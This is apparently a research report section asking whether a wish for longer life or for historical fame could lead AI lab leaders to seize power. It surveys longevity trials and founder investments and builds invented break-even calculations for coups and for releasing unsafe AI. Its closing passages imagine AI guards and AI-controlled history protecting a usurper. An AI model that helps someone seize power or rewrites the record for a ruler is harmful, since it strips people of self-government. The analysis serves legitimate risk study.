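
Evidence from animals gives some reason to hope for radical life extension. Amodei writes in *Machines of Loving Grace* that existing drugs raise the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 percent with limited ill effects, and that some turtles live for 200 years. But rats live only about three years, and a drug that adds a year to a rat's life may do little for humans, who already live much longer.

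Much of the recent money has gone into cellular reprogramming. The biologist Shinya Yamanaka found four genes that turn an adult cell back into something like an embryonic one, and he shared a Nobel Prize for it in 2012. Fully reprogramming cells inside a living body can cause tumours, so researchers try to reprogram them only partially. In 2020 David Sinclair of Harvard restored vision in blind mice this way, according to Longevity.Technology's *FDA clears first human trial of epigenetic reprogramming therapy*.

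Life Biosciences, which Sinclair co-founded, is now testing a version called ER-100 in people with eye diseases such as glaucoma. A doctor injects three of the four genes into the eye, and the patient takes a daily antibiotic for eight weeks to switch the genes on. The company announced its first results on 8 October 2026. None of the first three patients had serious side effects, and two showed early signs of better vision, according to 凤凰网's *全球首个细胞“返老还童”人体试验取得阶段性成功* (2026). An independent safety committee then allowed the company to triple the dose.

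Results from three patients without a comparison group cannot show that a treatment works, and this trial mainly tests safety. National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026) reports that the trial will eventually include 12 people with glaucoma and may last five years. Even complete success would fall far short of showing that ER-100 extends life. Axios' *Longevity medicine's do-or-die moment* (2026) points out that any later trial of effectiveness would have to test whether ER-100 treats glaucoma, not whether it slows ageing.

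Showing that a drug slows ageing is hard because people take decades to age. Researchers therefore want "clocks", chemical measurements that estimate a person's biological age. *Rentosertib puts aging clocks to the clinical test* (Garth, 2026) describes a trial of an AI-discovered drug for lung disease in which six such clocks gave younger readings. The drug may have slowed ageing, or the readings may only reflect improvement in the patients' lungs.

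Nobody has yet shown that any treatment extends human life beyond its present maximum. Bozrova (2026), in *From snake oil to biohacking*, concludes that there is no convincing scientific answer to whether medicine can substantially lengthen life, and that the advanced anti-ageing treatments sold to the very wealthy almost always turn out to be quackery.

### What technology founders have spent and said

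Several founders have put large sums into companies that want to change this.

| Backer | Company | Money | Stage in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larry Page, through Google | Calico | Google founded it in 2013 | Research on the biology of ageing |
| Sam Altman | Retro Biosciences | $180 million, made public in March 2023 | First human trial under way |
| Jeff Bezos, reportedly | Altos Labs | Part of $3 billion at its launch in 2022 | Research on reprogramming |
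| Brian Armstrong | NewLimit | $110 million from 2021, with Blake Byers | First human trial planned for 2027 |
| Peter Thiel, through Founders Fund | NewLimit | Led a $435 million round in 2026 | As above |

Altman's stake in Retro is the most informative because he runs a frontier AI company. Retro aims to add ten years to human life, and Prakash (2023) reported that he had invested $180 million in it. Fortune (2025) reported that in January 2025 he planned to contribute to a further $1 billion round. If his fortune was about $3 billion in 2023, the first investment was 6 percent of it, a far larger share than Elon Musk spent of his own fortune on politics.

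These sums don't measure how much anyone wants to live longer, however, because an investment can also pay off. Axios puts Retro's recent valuation at $1.8 billion and NewLimit's at $3.1 billion. Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, made a serious commitment when he sold 2 percent of his holdings in it to start NewLimit (Fortune 2023), but he kept the rest. He, Bezos and Thiel also don't run any of the AI companies discussed here, so there is less evidence about lab leaders than the list of backers suggests.

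Thiel's interest is at least partly a matter of principle. In his 2009 essay on libertarianism, he wrote that he opposed the ideology that every individual's death is inevitable. Bill Gates, by contrast, said in a remark quoted by Generations that it seemed "pretty egocentric" for rich people to fund longer lives for themselves while malaria and tuberculosis remain, though he admitted it would be nice to live longer.

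Musk thinks radical life extension is achievable but has argued against pursuing it. In January 2026 he said on a podcast that longevity was "an extremely solvable problem", according to IBTimes UK's *Musk Declares Human Death Could Be Beaten With 'Extremely Solvable' Longevity Breakthrough*. IBTimes UK's *'If They Don't Die'* describes older remarks in which he opposed trying to make people live for a very long time. He argued that people rarely change their minds, so society would ossify if those with old ideas didn't die. If he means it, this motive is weak in him, though he may have changed his mind since.

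### The forecast that AI could double human life

The best-known forecast about AI and ageing is in a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei. He assumes AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies. He argues that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive most progress in biology, and that the same small group of researchers often makes them. To him, this suggests that talent is scarce, so adding millions of capable AIs could speed up such discoveries at least tenfold. Biology would then make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

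He expects, among other things, that the human lifespan will double to about 150. After that, people might reach what he calls "escape velocity", when medicine lengthens life faster than people age. Most people alive today could then live as long as they wanted, although he says there is "certainly no guarantee this is biologically possible".

Amodei supports the figure of 150 by noting that life expectancy nearly doubled in the 20th century, from about 40 to about 75. This is weak support, as he partly concedes, because most of that gain came from preventing childhood deaths, which doesn't require slowing ageing. His argument about the pace of discovery is stronger, and in 2026 AI systems are already solving research problems in mathematics that defeated experts. Biology has delays that mathematics lacks, since cells, animals and patients take time to respond. Fight Aging!'s *Partial Reprogramming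 Concern Altos Labs is Becoming Less Stealthy* (2026) gives fifteen years as a typical delay between initial research and the clinic. Amodei argues that treatments with large effects get through trials much faster, as the COVID vaccines did in nine months. But a trial can show within months that a vaccine works, whereas showing this for a drug against ageing in that time would require a reliable clock for measuring ageing.

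AI companies also work on biology. Contrary Research reports that Retro has a partnership with OpenAI, and in 2025 OpenAI said that a model developed with Retro had redesigned two of Yamanaka's proteins to work better in laboratory cells. Demis Hassabis runs a drug discovery company, Isomorphic Labs, alongside Google DeepMind. Leaders who want longer lives can therefore already use their AI for longevity research lawfully, and Altman can do so through Retro, which he has funded.

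### From wanting a longer life to wanting power

A leader who wants to live much longer could have a reason to seize power. Advanced AI may make a much longer life possible, so the leader would want it soon, and under enough control that it doesn't kill them. As ruler, they could direct the AI and the laboratories.

The last step doesn't follow, because a leader who wants to live longer can try to do so legally by building AI quickly, investing in biology and lobbying for faster drug approval. The wish becomes a reason to seize power only if the treatment would otherwise come too late, or if someone would withhold it or a government would ban it.

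The risk that life extension will come too late for a lab leader would be a reason to seize power only if a ruler could speed up the research. A ruler could spend a national budget on the problem and skip safety trials, but could not make cells age faster so that an experiment finished sooner. A coup might also wreck the supply chains that laboratories need. Rulers also have a poor record in this field, and people who fear a ruler have good reason to report that a treatment is working. China's first emperor, Qin Shi Huang, took mercury, and six other Chinese rulers died from elixirs of immortality, Bozrova writes. In the Soviet Union, Alexander Bogomolets won government backing for a serum meant to slow ageing, and then the Stalin Prize. He died in 1946 at 65, and four years later his doctrine was declared unscientific.

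In an ordinary market, companies are unlikely to withhold life-extension treatments. A company that could slow ageing would have billions of customers, and NewLimit says its approach could preserve health in nearly everyone. If the first treatments were expensive, lab leaders would be among the first to get them. A rival who had seized power might withhold them, but a lab leader who seized power to prevent that would really be motivated by fear of the rival.

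A ban is the most plausible of the three, and it is more likely to target AI than medicine. If a government halted frontier AI for 30 years, a 55-year-old lab leader might lose the chance of a longer life. Yet Amodei, who made the forecast, wants to limit the pace of AI, and OpenAI says it has paused some of its training. Either these leaders don't put their own lifespans first, or they think dangerous AI is more likely to shorten their lives than a delay is.

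### Expected years of life

Suppose a leader cares only about living as long as possible. Let n be the number of years left without treatment and N the number with it. Let a be the chance of getting the treatment in time by lawful means, and b the chance after a successful seizure. If failure means death, or a prison sentence that the leader considers no better, the break-even probability is:

p* = [n + a(N − n)] / [n + b(N − n)]

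The numerator is the expected years of life if the leader does nothing, and the denominator is the expected years if the leader successfully seizes power. The table sets N at 200.

| Leader's situation | n | a | b | Expected years, doing nothing | Expected years, after success | p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 50, no treatment is possible | 35 | 0% | 0% | 35 | 35 | 100% |
| Aged 50, companies will sell any treatment | 35 | 50% | 60% | 118 | 134 | 88% |
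| Aged 50, a ban makes treatment unlikely | 35 | 5% | 60% | 43 | 134 | 32% |
| Aged 80, treatment will probably come too late | 8 | 5% | 30% | 18 | 66 | 27% |

These numbers are invented, and the values of b are generous because they rest on the assumption that a ruler can speed up progress in biology. Even so, a 50-year-old who expects to be able to buy the treatment needs an 88 percent chance of success. The threshold is low only for someone who has little hope of extending their life by lawful means.

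Expecting a longer life does not always make a leader more cautious. As N grows, p* approaches a/b, so for someone who hopes to live almost forever, the threshold depends only on the two chances of getting the treatment. In the row with the ban, it would fall from 32 percent towards 8 percent.

A leader who wants power for some other reason, and already expects a long life, has more to lose. Suppose defeating a rival is worth as much to the leader as 35 more good years. With 35 years to lose, the leader should accept even odds, because the possible gain equals the possible loss. With 200 years to lose, the leader should want an 85 percent chance of success. The threshold rises because the prize stays the same size. If ruling instead made every year twice as good, the gain would grow with the leader's lifespan and the threshold would stay at 50 percent.

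Someone close to death is in the opposite position. Marcus describes Mitrix Bio, a start-up that is beginning to treat customers who may die before larger companies finish their research. Trying an unproven treatment can be sensible for a person with a year to live, and much worse gambles can be too, if they consider only their own interests. The 80-year-old in the table, for example, would accept a 73 percent chance of a fatal failure.

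The same calculation applies if the leader, instead of attempting a coup, releases an unsafe AI system in the hope of an early cure and accepts some chance that it kills everyone. The 50-year-old who expects to buy the treatment would accept a risk of only 12 percent. That is still frighteningly high, and rushing a release may be legal, so a wish for longer life seems much more likely to make a leader reckless with AI than to make them seize power.

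The seven leaders listed at the start of the report are only 41 to 55 years old. In his essay, Amodei imagines the medical advances arriving 7 to 12 years after he wrote it. Musk, the oldest of the seven, would be 65 at the end of that period. A serious illness or a much slower timetable could change any leader's calculation, and outsiders might not know about the illness.

### Rulers who do not age

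On 3 September 2025, before a military parade in Beijing, a live microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin, both 72, discussing how long people might live. According to The Moscow Times' *Putin and Xi Caught on Hot Mic Discussing Longevity and ‘Immortality’* (2025), Putin's interpreter said doctors could keep transplanting organs and people might "even achieve immortality". Xi replied that people might live to 150 this century. Putin later confirmed to reporters that they had discussed the subject, and said modern treatments gave grounds for hope.

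The biology was doubtful. Semafor's *Putin, Xi discuss immortality in hot-mic moment* (2025) notes that ageing affects the whole body, so repeatedly replacing one organ is unlikely to help, and Pattillo (2025) adds that surgeons cannot transplant a brain. The exchange lasted less than a minute and may have been small talk between two men in their seventies. But Putin has been in power since 2000, and constitutional changes can extend a ruler's tenure only until he dies.

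If medicine could prevent death from aging, seizing power would be worth more, because whoever succeeded could expect to rule for centuries. Musk's worry that longer lives would keep old ideas in place would also apply most strongly to a dictator, whose ideas are harder for citizens to ignore.

A ruler who does not age can still be killed, though, and the risk accumulates over a longer life. Suppose ruling by force adds a 1 percent chance of violent death each year. Someone who would otherwise live 35 more years can expect about 30 years as a ruler, while someone who would otherwise live 200 more can expect only about 86. Even if the seizure were certain to succeed, the longer-lived leader would need each year of ruling to be 2.3 times as good as a year in their present position to make up for the years lost. The shorter-lived leader would need it to be only 1.2 times as good. The danger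 might also rise, because opponents could no longer wait for the ruler to die of old age. Obedient AI guards might reduce it, but a leader who most wants to stay alive would be safer as a rich private citizen with early access to treatment.

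## Historical reputation as a motive and a deterrent

A leader who cannot live for centuries may still hope to be remembered for that long. The legacy motive is the wish to be remembered well after death, or the separate wish to have lasting effects. Someone who pays for a hospital and puts their name on it wants credit, while an anonymous donor only wants the hospital to exist. A scandal would damage the named donor's reputation without closing the hospital.

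Disgrace therefore frustrates only the wish to be remembered well. Georges Danton told France's revolutionary assembly in 1793 that he didn't care if his reputation was ruined, so long as France was free. A lab leader who felt the same about humanity's future would worry about disgrace only if it might lead later generations to undo the leader's work.

### Experiments on legacy

The psychologist Kimberly Wade-Benzoni, who studies how people treat later generations, says a good legacy offers "symbolic immortality". People usually give less to help those in need in the future than those in need now. The Association for Psychological Science's *Reminders of Mortality Increase Concern for Environmental Legacy* describes an experiment in which thinking about death led participants to direct donations from a lottery towards future people instead. But experiments that use reminders of death have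 a poor replication record. Many Labs 4, in which many laboratories repeated a better-known experiment of this kind, found no clear effect.

In *Leaving a legacy*, Wade-Benzoni, Sondak and Galinsky report six experiments on what people pass on. Participants who allocated burdens to later generations thought more about their legacy, and felt more guilt and shame, than those who allocated benefits. If this applies outside the laboratory, leaders who believe AI could be catastrophic probably think more about their legacy than leaders who see only its benefits.

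Zaval, Markowitz and Weber (2015), in *How Will I Be Remembered?*, tested whether thinking about legacy changes behaviour. They recruited 312 Americans online and asked a randomly chosen group to write a short essay about what they wanted future generations to remember them for. The control group wrote nothing. Everyone then answered questions about climate change and decided how much of a possible $10 bonus to give to an environmental charity.

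| Measure | Essay group | Control group | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average donation | $3.34 | $2.31 | 0.34 |
| Intention to act on climate change (1 to 6) | 3.05 | 2.73 | 0.36 |
| Belief in climate change and responsibility for it (1 to 7) | 5.39 | 5.11 | 0.23 |

The effects are small to moderate, and legacy may not explain all of them. Because the control group wrote no essay, writing about any worthy subject might have had the same effect. Zaval and colleagues also found only weak evidence that the extra donations came from a stronger legacy motive.

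There seems to be no independent replication. The closest is *The Andrew Carnegie Effect* (Paek, Goya-Tocchetto and Wade-Benzoni, 2025), which found that people who reflected on their legacy allocated more of their wealth to charities and less to their families. Wade-Benzoni worked on that study too.

Neither study separates the two wishes. Zaval and colleagues measured the legacy motive by asking people whether they cared what future generations thought of them and whether they wanted to leave a positive mark on society, then averaged the answers. The essay instructions also asked for positive effects on others, so it isn't surprising that participants became more generous. A leader who believed their own rule would be good for humanity could write the same essay and become more eager to rule.

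In follow-up experiments, thinking about legacy seemed to change behaviour only when people felt some control over the outcome. Few people have as much control over the future of AI as lab leaders do, so concern for legacy may influence them more than most, whether it encourages them to seize power or deters them.

### How people rate inventors and conquerors

If AI turns out as well as its makers hope, people may remember lab leaders as great inventors. If those leaders seized power, people would instead class them with conquerors such as Caesar and Napoleon. Many think this would not be so bad, because people admire conquerors.

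*“Heroes” and “Villains” of World History across Cultures* (Hanke, Liu and colleagues, 2015) reports a survey, conducted mostly in 2007 and 2008, of 6,902 university students in 37 countries. The students rated their feelings about 40 historical figures from 1 (extremely negative) to 7 (extremely positive), with 4 as neutral.

| Figure | Known for | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | Physics | 6.11 |
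| Thomas Edison | Inventions | 5.39 |
| Abraham Lincoln | Elected president who led his country through civil war | 5.18 |
| Bill Gates | Founding Microsoft | 4.95 |
| George Washington | Winning a war, then giving up power | 4.79 |
| Alexander the Great | Conquest, after inheriting a throne | 4.74 |
| Napoleon | Taking power in a coup, then conquest | 4.07 |
| Genghis Khan | Conquest | 3.81 |
| Lenin | Taking power by force | 3.66 |
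| Mao Zedong | Taking power in a civil war | 3.50 |
| Joseph Stalin | Ruling by terror | 2.84 |
| George W. Bush | Elected president who started the Iraq war | 2.58 |
| Adolf Hitler | Dictatorship, war and genocide | 1.76 |

The students did not admire usurpers much. Napoleon's average rating was almost exactly neutral, and Lenin's and Mao's were lower. Alexander scored higher, but he inherited his throne. Caesar wasn't on the list. Scientists scored highest, and students in different countries agreed about them more than about almost anyone else. Gates, a technology founder who was still alive, scored higher than every conqueror.

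The list also overstates how well history remembers usurpers, because Hanke and colleagues took most of the names from earlier surveys that asked people to nominate important figures. Those surveys would miss the many generals and politicians who seized power and are now almost forgotten. A leader who hopes to be another Napoleon is more likely to be forgotten too.

Still, the students rated Bush less favourably than Stalin, who was responsible for vastly more deaths, and were nearly neutral about Genghis Khan. Hanke and colleagues think opinions of conquerors move towards neutral as living memories fade. A leader who cared only about their reputation in 500 years might therefore expect people to forgive a great deal.

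Opinions also vary between countries. Hanke and colleagues classed about 16 percent of the students as "Political Realist", including 82 percent of the Chinese sample and less than 1 percent of the American one. These students rated conquerors and communist dictators somewhat positively, but they also rated scientists highly, so a lab leader would not need to seize power to win their good opinion.

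Some people may care more about fame than about being liked. *Pantheon 1.0, a manually verified dataset of globally famous biographies* measures fame partly by how many language editions of Wikipedia have an article about a person. Alexander has articles in 138 editions, Caesar in 128 and Genghis Khan in 121, which puts each of them among the most famous people of their era. But Washington has articles in 134 and Isaac Newton in 191. Conquest can make someone famous for thousands of years, but a leader who may already go down in history for building AI doesn't need conquest to be remembered.

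### Who controls the history books

Students in 37 countries can judge Genghis Khan freely partly because his heirs no longer rule them. Stalin's reputation shows how much such judgements can depend on later governments. In April 2025, 42 percent of Russians named him among the most outstanding people of all time, up 18 percentage points from December 1991, according to Levada Center's *The Most Outstanding People of All Time and Nations* (2025). He ranked first, ahead of Vladimir Putin at 31 percent. The share of Russians who agreed that Stalin was a "great leader" doubled between 2016 and 2021, to 56 percent, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2021).

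Ukrainians lived under Stalin too, but only 7 percent of them call him a great leader, while 62 percent disagree (Dovhaniuk 2026, in *Poll*). The war with Russia must explain some of the gap between Ukrainian and Russian opinion, but what people learn about the past probably matters too. The Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group cites a 2020 poll in which 41 percent of young Russians knew little or nothing about Stalin's repression. It also says that a Russian court imprisoned Yury Dmitriev, a historian who had helped to uncover mass graves from the Terror.

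Russians may not tell pollsters what they really think, so the figures could overstate their admiration for Stalin. Even so, the figures make it hard to argue that people always condemn tyrants eventually. Stalin died in 1953, and his reputation in Russia has improved under a government he did not choose, since the Soviet Union collapsed.

A ruler with advanced AI could control what people learned far more thoroughly than past rulers could, perhaps for as long as the AI lasted. That would satisfy someone who wants statues, but not someone who wants sincere admiration, which no ruler can force from living subjects or later generations.

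### Fame from giving up power

George Washington is the usual example of someone who became more famous by giving up power than he could have by keeping it. On 23 December 1783, after winning the American War of Independence, he resigned as commander-in-chief and went home to his farm. Many people thought he could have made himself king or dictator. The historian Gordon Wood, in the Virginia Quarterly Review, calls the resignation the greatest act of Washington's life and the one that made him famous. Other victorious generals, such as Oliver Cromwell, had expected political power as their reward.

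King George III supposedly said that if Washington returned to private life, he would be the greatest man in the world. The quotation is less reliable than its popularity suggests. Library of Congress' *George Washington, “The Greatest Man in the World”?* (2022) traces it to the painter Benjamin West, who told the story to two diarists. In one version, the king said this during the war. In the other, he was speaking after Washington had declined a third term as president, and called him "the greatest character of the age".

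There is better evidence that Washington cared about his reputation. When Virginia gave him 150 shares in two canal companies, he wrote to nearly everyone he knew to ask how accepting them would look, and eventually gave them to a college. In 1787 he hesitated to attend the convention that wrote the US Constitution because he had promised to retire. Wood says he went because he feared people would think he wanted the government to fail so that he could lead a military takeover. Concern for his reputation restrained him from seizing power and also made him go out of his way to avoid being suspected of wanting to.

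Washington already had a superb reputation by then, and he lived among people who prized this kind of restraint. The students' ratings suggest that such restraint impresses the wider world less, since he scored only 0.05 points higher than Alexander, who never gave up power.

Historians don't rank restraint above everything. Wood complains about a poll of 900 American historians that put Washington third among presidents, behind Lincoln and Franklin Roosevelt. Both used their powers aggressively in a crisis, and Roosevelt broke Washington's custom of serving only two terms. A leader could take this as a sign that historians forgive strong measures in an emergency, but both men answered to voters throughout. Lincoln held an election during the Civil War, at a time when he expected to be voted out.

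A lab leader would also struggle to earn fame like Washington's simply by not seizing power. Washington gave up power publicly, but nobody will praise a chief executive for not carrying out a coup that the public never knew was possible. To get similar credit, the leader would have to give up power visibly, for instance by handing over voting control or accepting oversight that they couldn't later remove.

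### A prize for leaving office

The Sudanese-born telecoms billionaire Mo Ibrahim tried to make giving up power more rewarding. His foundation's Ibrahim Prize, created in 2006, pays a former African leader $5 million over ten years and then $200,000 a year for life. Campbell, in *Yet Again, No Mo Ibrahim Prize Awarded*, notes that winners can apply for another $200,000 a year for their own philanthropy. The winner must have come to power democratically, served only the constitutional term, left office in the past three years and shown exceptional leadership, according to Africanews' *No ex-African leader makes mark for $5m 2016 Mo Ibrahim Prize* (2017).

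Few leaders have met the prize's criteria. Six won it between 2007 and 2024, not counting an honorary award to Nelson Mandela, and the committee chose nobody in the other 12 years, most recently 2024. The Mo Ibrahim Foundation (2025), which announced the 2024 decision, says it reserves the prize for exceptional candidates.

Nobody seems to have measured whether the prize persuades leaders to step down. Africa Is a Country's *Mo Ibrahim does not have all the answers* (2021) argues that the prize has had no discernible effect, because a president can make far more money by staying in office. The article notes that the research group Freedom House rated 14 African countries "Not Free" in 2006 and 20 in 2021. But it also blames the war on terror and the 2008 financial crisis for the decline in freedom, and democracy might have fared worse without the prize.

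The political scientist Chris Blattman guessed that the prize would have little influence on most leaders. He gave the example of Uganda's president, Yoweri Museveni, who had pursued a vision for his country for two decades and was unlikely to hand it to a personal enemy. Blattman argued that a leader with principles would not sacrifice them for cash. This objection is even stronger for lab leaders. Five million dollars is 0.05 percent of a $10 billion fortune, so only the honour could matter to someone that rich.

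*Africa's Lame Ducks* (Carbone and Cassani, 2023) offers indirect evidence about honour as a motive. Presidents in sub-Saharan Africa reached their term limits 45 times between 1990 and 2020. They stepped down on time in 21 cases and tried to stay in the other 24. Under the presidents who obeyed the limits, the rule of law was generally better in the final term than in the first, especially in the courts.

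Carbone and Cassani suggest that these presidents wanted to leave a good legacy. They also suggest that a president who can't run again has no need to bend the rules to win, and may want fair courts in case a successor prosecutes them. The study doesn't establish how much each reason contributed, or test whether the prize had an effect. Mahamadou Issoufou of Niger, who won the prize for 2020, was an exception to the pattern because the rule of law worsened in his second term.

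The prize may also be too unpredictable to work as an incentive. *Mo Ibrahim Recipients, Governance, and the IIAG*, an article in a Harvard student journal, compared the first three winners with the foundation's governance index. Mauritius ranked first every year without producing a winner, while Mozambique's average rank under Joaquim Chissano, who did win, was about 20th. I-CONnect, a blog on constitutional law, notes that the winners all respected their term limits. But a president who does so still can't count on the prize, while one who succeeds in staying in office is sure to benefit.

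### AI leaders and Oppenheimer

People often compare the makers of AI with J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. In *The 'Oppenheimer Moment' That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders* (Pillay, 2025), Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, recalls a scene from the 2023 film *Oppenheimer* in which scientists watch the military take their bomb away. He thinks some chief executives are beginning to feel the same loss of control over what they have built.

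Tegmark's comparison with Oppenheimer is about losing control rather than reputation, and the two concerns suggest different conduct. A leader who fears the same loss of control has a reason to resist when the government tries to take the technology. Oppenheimer's case offers some comfort to a leader who cares about reputation. The government revoked his security clearance in 1954, ending his influence over nuclear policy, but voided that decision in 2022, long after his death. Many people now remember him with sympathy, and they might feel very differently if he had tried to keep the bomb for himself.

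There is little public evidence of how much lab leaders care about their place in history. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in February 2025 that history would see this period as the beginning of "a golden age of innovation". He was making a prediction about the technology, at a summit where he had good reason to promote it. The same month, Demis Hassabis said that the people leading AI had "probably too much" responsibility, and Pillay notes that he has called for new international institutions to monitor AI. This is closer to Washington's attitude, though Hassabis has not had to give anything up. Dario Amodei has compared himself with Leo Szilard, which suggests that he thinks about historical parallels, but Szilard is remembered mostly for his warnings.

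### When reputation deters

Reputation should deter a leader who cares what free people will think, expects them to remain free to judge, and sees that seizing power would be wrong. A leader who doesn't see that it would be wrong may expect gratitude instead of disgrace. At his 1953 trial for the failed barracks attack, Fidel Castro told the court that history would absolve him. Hitler said much the same at his 1924 trial for a failed coup in Munich, but the students put him last of the 40. Defendants have an obvious reason to talk like this, so we can't tell how many usurpers believe it.

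The students' ratings allow a rough calculation of how sure a leader would have to be. Suppose a leader cares only about reputation and can expect a rating like Gates's, 4.95, by staying within the law. If they seize power and people come to see them as a rescuer, they get Lincoln's 5.18. If the attempt fails, or succeeds and people condemn it, they get Stalin's 2.84. The chance of both succeeding and being vindicated would have to be at least:

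(4.95 − 2.84) / (5.18 − 2.84) ≈ 90%

Someone who was 95 percent sure of success would therefore also need to be 95 percent sure of vindication. That is a strong deterrent, because an admired inventor has little to gain in reputation and a lot to lose. The lost reputation would be a large part of the loss term L in the earlier break-even formula.

The deterrent depends on the leader having a good reputation to lose. If they expected future generations to be neutral about them, a 50 percent chance would be enough. If they expected a rating of 3, because their AI had caused a disaster or put millions of people out of work, the threshold would fall to 7 percent. A leader in that position might see seizing power as the only remaining way to be remembered well, particularly if it gave them control of the history books.
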